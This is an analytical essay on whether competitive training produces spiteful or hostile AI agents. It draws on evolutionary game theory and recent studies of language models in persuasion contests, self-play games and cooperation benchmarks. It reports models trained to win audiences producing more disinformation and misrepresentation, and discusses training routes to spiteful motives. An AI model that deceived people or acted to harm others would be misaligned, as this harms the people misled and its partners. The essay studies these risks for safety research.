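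An analyst can still measure how much these omissions matter by training at least two algorithms from several starting points in each environment. If conduct varies more within environments than between them, a payoff measure can predict little of the variation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, changing only the learning rule changed the average reward by 92% of the difference between the rewards for mutual defection and mutual cooperation (own calculation).

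## Whether competitive training carries over to new situations

Payoffs alone don't determine how agents behave, even in the environment where they train. The most ambitious prediction is that agents trained under opposed interests will stay hostile when their partners or rewards change. Self-interest alone would not have this effect, since a selfish agent stops attacking once attacking no longer benefits it. Lasting hostility requires either a habit that the agent fails to unlearn or spite, which *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) defines as a willingness to accept a loss to harm someone.

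The stag hunt separates spite from self-interest. Each agent gets 4 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0, so defecting against a cooperating partner lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and its partner's by 4. If an agent subtracts β times its partner's payoff from its own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 − 4β to it and defecting alone is worth 3, so it defects once β is above 0.25 (own calculation).

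In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that wants points and an agent that wants its rival to lose will make the same choices, so the game can't distinguish them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that cooperation has no benefit in such a game, so an agent that never learned to cooperate might make the same choices too. All three can earn the same reward throughout training and still behave differently in a stag hunt afterwards.

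### When selection favours spite

Whether selection produces spite depends partly on how it compares agents. In standard evolutionary models, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average, which rules out spite. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes work by Morgan and Steiglitz in which a strategy instead spreads if it outscores the opponents it meets, which allows spite to evolve.

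Suppose nearly every agent in a population playing a stag hunt cooperates. Cooperators average about 4 points and defectors about 3, so selection on average scores favours cooperation. But a defector finishes 3 points ahead of each cooperator it meets, so selection on match results favours defection, until everyone defects and earns 1 (own calculation). So two developers using the same game could end up with different agents if one keeps the winner of each match and the other keeps the agents with the highest average scores.

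Selecting agents by their relative scores favours spite less in large groups. If an agent lowers its own score by 1 to lower one rival's by 4, its lead over the average of the other N − 1 agents changes by 4/(N − 1) − 1. The lead grows by 3 in a pair but shrinks in any group of more than five (own calculation). *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Under strong selection, spite was less common in a population of 100 than in populations of 10 or 20.

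Spite can also spread when selection rewards only an agent's own payoff, provided that other agents can see the spite and respond to it. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, discuss a game in which player i chooses an amount a_i and earns

a_i(κa_j + m − a_i).

Each player maximises its own payoff plus a weight times the other player's payoff, and selection acts on the weight. Earlier work found that the only evolutionarily stable weight is κ/(2 − κ), which is negative when κ is negative.

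With κ = −1 and m = 12, the players are like two firms whose price falls as their total output rises, and the stable weight is −1/3. The payoffs for selfish firms and firms with this degree of spite are (own calculations):

| | Selfish rival | Spiteful rival |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish firm | 16, 16 | 12.96, 17.28 |
| Spiteful firm | 17.28, 12.96 | 13.5, 13.5 |

The table is a prisoner's dilemma in which the strategies are preferences. A spiteful firm produces more than a selfish one, and its rival, expecting this, produces less. The spiteful firm gains from the rival's response, but two spiteful firms each earn less than two selfish firms would.

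A rival that can't see the firm's preference produces the usual 4 units, and the spiteful firm earns 15.56, less than the 16 it would earn by being selfish (own calculation). *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov) shows that only selfish preferences are stable when players can't see each other's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues still assume that preferences are visible, because players may learn them over repeated encounters, but acknowledge that players often have reasons to send misleading signals.

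Selection can favour players who place a negative weight on others' payoffs even when the players' interests are not opposed. *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game* (Cheikbossian and Peña, 2026) analyses a public good that benefits everyone equally. When one player's effort makes the others' efforts more productive, selection favours players who care about the others' payoffs. Selection can favour a negative weight when efforts can easily replace one another. Players with this negative weight do less work, and the others partly make up for it.

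The effect is small in large groups. In one version of the model with replaceable efforts, the predicted weight is −0.09 for two players and −0.02 for ten (own calculations, with a benefit exponent of 0.5, a cost exponent of 2 and a complementarity of 0.25). If efforts are even easier to replace, a population can split into several types with different preferences. Even in these simple models, a measure of how opposed the players' payoffs are would therefore not be enough to predict which preferences evolve.

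A player without spite can also get the benefit of commitment by always choosing the same aggressive action. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that once such players are possible, other-regarding preferences are no longer the only stable outcome. If complex strategies are also penalized, a fixed action wins in a single game. But a player facing many games needs a separate fixed action for each. In numerical experiments with a large enough penalty for game-specific rules, preferences such as spite or altruism became stable again. If AI training works similarly, training on many different contests would be more likely to produce general spite than training on one.

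### From evolution to AI training

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, applied these ideas to machine learning in 2023. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* uses a stricter definition of spite, an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. It describes four ways that training might produce this motivation:

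- Other agents might give in to a spiteful agent because they expect it to accept the costs of a fight.
- Harming others might reliably lead to high reward, as in zero-sum games or when developers select the highest-scoring agent in a group.
- An agent might copy spite from human examples or infer it from human preferences.
- An agent might generalise badly from training that contained little or no pressure towards spite.

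The bad-generalisation route is particularly hard to detect. Suppose two agents cooperate because each threatens to defect permanently if the other defects. Neither carries out the threat during training, so training doesn't correct the response if it is too harsh. The harshness would appear only when an agent meets a partner that defects, perhaps by accident.

The report suggests selecting agents on their absolute scores and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. These changes would take little effort, but the Center on Long-Term Risk is not confident that they would work. It says the link between a training environment and a misaligned AI's eventual goals is very unclear. Early motives might disappear later in training, or combine into unpredictable goals. Developers also want agents to punish some uncooperative behaviour, so a test for spite has to distinguish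 between punishment meant as a deterrent and harm that the agent wants for its own sake.

In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) makes a broader argument about competition between developers. He says that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may be a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies. *The Selfish Machine* reports the optimists' reply that the comparison with evolved life fails for AI. Even if Hendrycks is right, a selfish agent would still cooperate with a reliable partner in a stag hunt.

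### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win customers, votes or attention makes them less honest. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

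For each training item, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each explained their thoughts and chose a message. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained it to reproduce the message most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind that message. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict what the audience members thought.

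El and Zou tested the trained models against the originals in front of the simulated audience. A gain of 6.3 points means that the trained model won 56.3% of the comparisons instead of the 50% expected from equal models. GPT-4o separately checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the gains in points and the relative changes in how often GPT-4o found each kind of harm:

| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
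|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** gain | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Misrepresentation | +57.1% | +39.6% | +5.7% | +14.0% |
| **Elections:** gain | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Disinformation | +22.3% | +26.8% | +26.2% | +26.2% |
| Populism | +12.5% | +11.9% | +6.2% | +8.5% |
| **Social media:** gain | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Disinformation | +139.2% | +188.6% | −14.7% | −28.9% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | +5.6% | +16.3% | +26.5% | +39.8% |

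The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, and the run with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. The summary's election figures, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, also come from different models. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single run.

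Most of the harms were rare, so a large percentage change can mean only a few messages. Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57.1% under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 to 15 messages in 1,024, while its sales barely improved. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is more substantial, from about 17 messages to 49 (own calculations). Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both methods, although its posts became more popular.

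The results also depended on how the audience was described. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by demographic details, such as age and income, instead of biographies. Populism rose by an average of 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Disinformation on social media rose in only one of the four training runs. But the gains in persuasion extended to people, who chose one trained Llama model's pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

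These results don't show that rivalry caused the dishonesty. Both messages in each training comparison came from the same model. Consistently choosing the more appealing of two drafts would produce the same kind of training data without a market. El and Zou report no comparison group trained without a competing message, so the experiment can't separate rivalry from pressure to please an audience.

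In one such control, audience members would rate each message on its own, and the model would then be trained on the highest-rated messages. If dishonesty rose as much as before, competition between messages would not be necessary for the increase. Another control would train the model on randomly chosen messages to check whether fine-tuning alone has an effect.

The study is also weak evidence that competitive training leads to hostility in new situations. The trained models wrote about new products, candidates and articles, but the tasks stayed the same. False claims mainly harm the people who believe them, and a model can make such claims to win people over without aiming to harm them or its rivals.

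### Zero-sum games that improved reasoning

Training on contests can change behaviour far outside those contests. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three games: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker, and a negotiation game scored as a win or a loss. One network played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. Each side received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

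The training contained no mathematics problems, but the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games by stronger players raised the average only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues found that the model worked through possible cases one by one in 72% of its games late in training and in 71% of its mathematics solutions.

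The model also improved at games it had not trained on. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, its win rate rose from 7.8% to 31.6% in Snake and from 49.6% to 84.0% in Truth and Deception. Some of this improvement may come from learning to follow the rules and the answer format. An instruction-tuned model without this game training won 57.6% of its matches across six games, close to the SPIRAL model's 59.5%.

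SPIRAL shows that what a model learns from zero-sum games can carry over to new situations, but it measured only reasoning and winning. Winning the game Truth and Deception takes skill, but it doesn't show whether a model would deceive a partner when honesty would bring a higher reward. The main experiments did not test cooperation, and Liu and colleagues list cooperative games as a possible extension of the training.

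A successor, *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), used the same three games but gave extra reward for reasoning that was abstract and developed from turn to turn. It tested the model on mathematics, general reasoning and programming, but again not on cooperation. The model's score on a set of competition problems from 2024 rose from 10% to 20%. Either team's models could be tested for cooperation with little effort by having the versions from before and after training play the stag hunt with a reliable cooperator.

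### Cooperation that carried over

The clearest evidence that a social disposition can carry over to new situations comes from cooperative training. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the Red-Black Game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, team members discuss their choice and vote. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The stakes are higher in three of the ten rounds.

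A larger model, Kimi-K2, played 10,000 games and wrote out its arguments for cooperating. Hsing and colleagues kept examples in which it cooperated and justified this by the welfare of both teams, whatever the opponent did. They removed examples that relied on retaliation, then trained Qwen3-14B to imitate the ones they kept. Qwen never learned from the payoffs of its own choices, so this was not reinforcement learning.

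Hsing and colleagues then placed the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulation with different rules. A hundred agents move around a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive. Each agent uses up one faster than the other, so neighbours can gain by trading. But an agent can break a deal after agreeing to it. One population used the trained model and another the original. Both received the same instructions to act as self-interested exploiters.

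| | Trained to cooperate | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters ending in a completed trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Agents that avoided starvation | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan, in steps | 72.4 | 44.3 |
| Average wealth at death | 144.6 | 47.5 |

The difference is large, and the new setting involved private bargaining instead of team votes. But completed trades benefit both sides, so they could reflect negotiating skill as well as goodwill. Each agent also traded only with copies of the same model, so the test doesn't show how the trained agents would fare against opponents that try to exploit them. A model trained on examples that ignore the opponent's behaviour might be easy to exploit.

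Hsing and colleagues suggest that training gave the agents a disposition that reshapes their beliefs. They base this partly on a score for each agent's moral outlook, from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The trained agents started at −0.8 and rose by an average of only 0.046, so the trading results are much stronger evidence than the change in outlook.

In the Red-Black Game, control teams made up entirely of models trained on general reasoning examples cooperated 31% of the time, compared with 95.6% for teams trained on cooperative examples and 24.8% for the original model. The content of the examples therefore mattered, not just the extra training. The main comparison in Sugarscape had no such control.

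Hsing and colleagues also trained a model on arguments for defecting and added it to a group of Llama models. The group's cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. Uncooperative behaviour can therefore spread through conversation within one game, but this test did not measure whether the model trained to defect stayed uncooperative in a different game. The model also learned by imitating hostile arguments, so the result does not show what a model would learn from opposed rewards.

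### Why differences between models don't reveal their cause

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 language models already in use, from seven developers, in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination and competitive games, so a model's skill at competing did not indicate how willing it was to cooperate.

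The two models at the extremes faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was in a group of 16 models that played one another as well as fixed strategies, with five trials of each pairing. Claude Opus 4.6 was in a group of nine models that played only fixed strategies, with one trial each. An agent that reciprocates will cooperate more if its partners do, so some of the gap could come from the opponents.

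Comparing the models' responses to the same move reduces this problem. After an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%. After an opponent defected, the figures were 4.5% and 1.0%. The models therefore differed mainly in how they treated a cooperative partner, which a test of learned hostility needs to measure.

Affonso can't attribute these differences to competitive training, because the study observed finished models and did not train any. The models also differ in size, data and training methods. Cooperation changed in opposite directions between versions, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. Nobody can say whether competitive training contributed to either change without knowing how much of it each version had. *Coopshift* (2026) compares released training stages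 under the same game rules. This can show when behaviour changes, but successive stages may also differ in ways other than how competitive they are.

The effect of a game's wording can also be mistaken for a disposition. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports that three larger models always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when asked for an immediate answer. The effect disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". With the original words, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting when asked to reason step by step. Affonso's games avoid the problem with labels by using neutral letters.

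### Training one model on opposed and shared rewards

None of these studies trains copies of the same model on opposed and on shared rewards and then compares them in a new game. A brief search found no such experiment, although one may exist. It would need at least three groups of copies, trained on the same mixed-motive games for the same number of steps. Each agent's reward would be its own score in the first group, its own score minus its partner's in the second, and the average of both scores in the third. The first group is needed as a baseline because a difference between the other two could come entirely from cooperative training making agents kinder.

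The researchers would then give every group the same new games, with neutral labels and ordinary individual rewards. The first could be the stag hunt with a partner that always cooperates. The second could let the agent give up 1 point to make its partner lose 4. Because the partner couldn't respond and there would be no further rounds, deterrence would have no value, so choosing to do this would suggest spite more strongly than defecting in the stag hunt would.

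An agent might still give up reward because it misunderstands the game or repeats a habit. Researchers could test its understanding by asking it to predict both players' payoffs. They could also train the agents briefly on the new rewards to see how quickly the behaviour fades, then move them to a third game to see whether the hostility returns. Each group would need several training runs.
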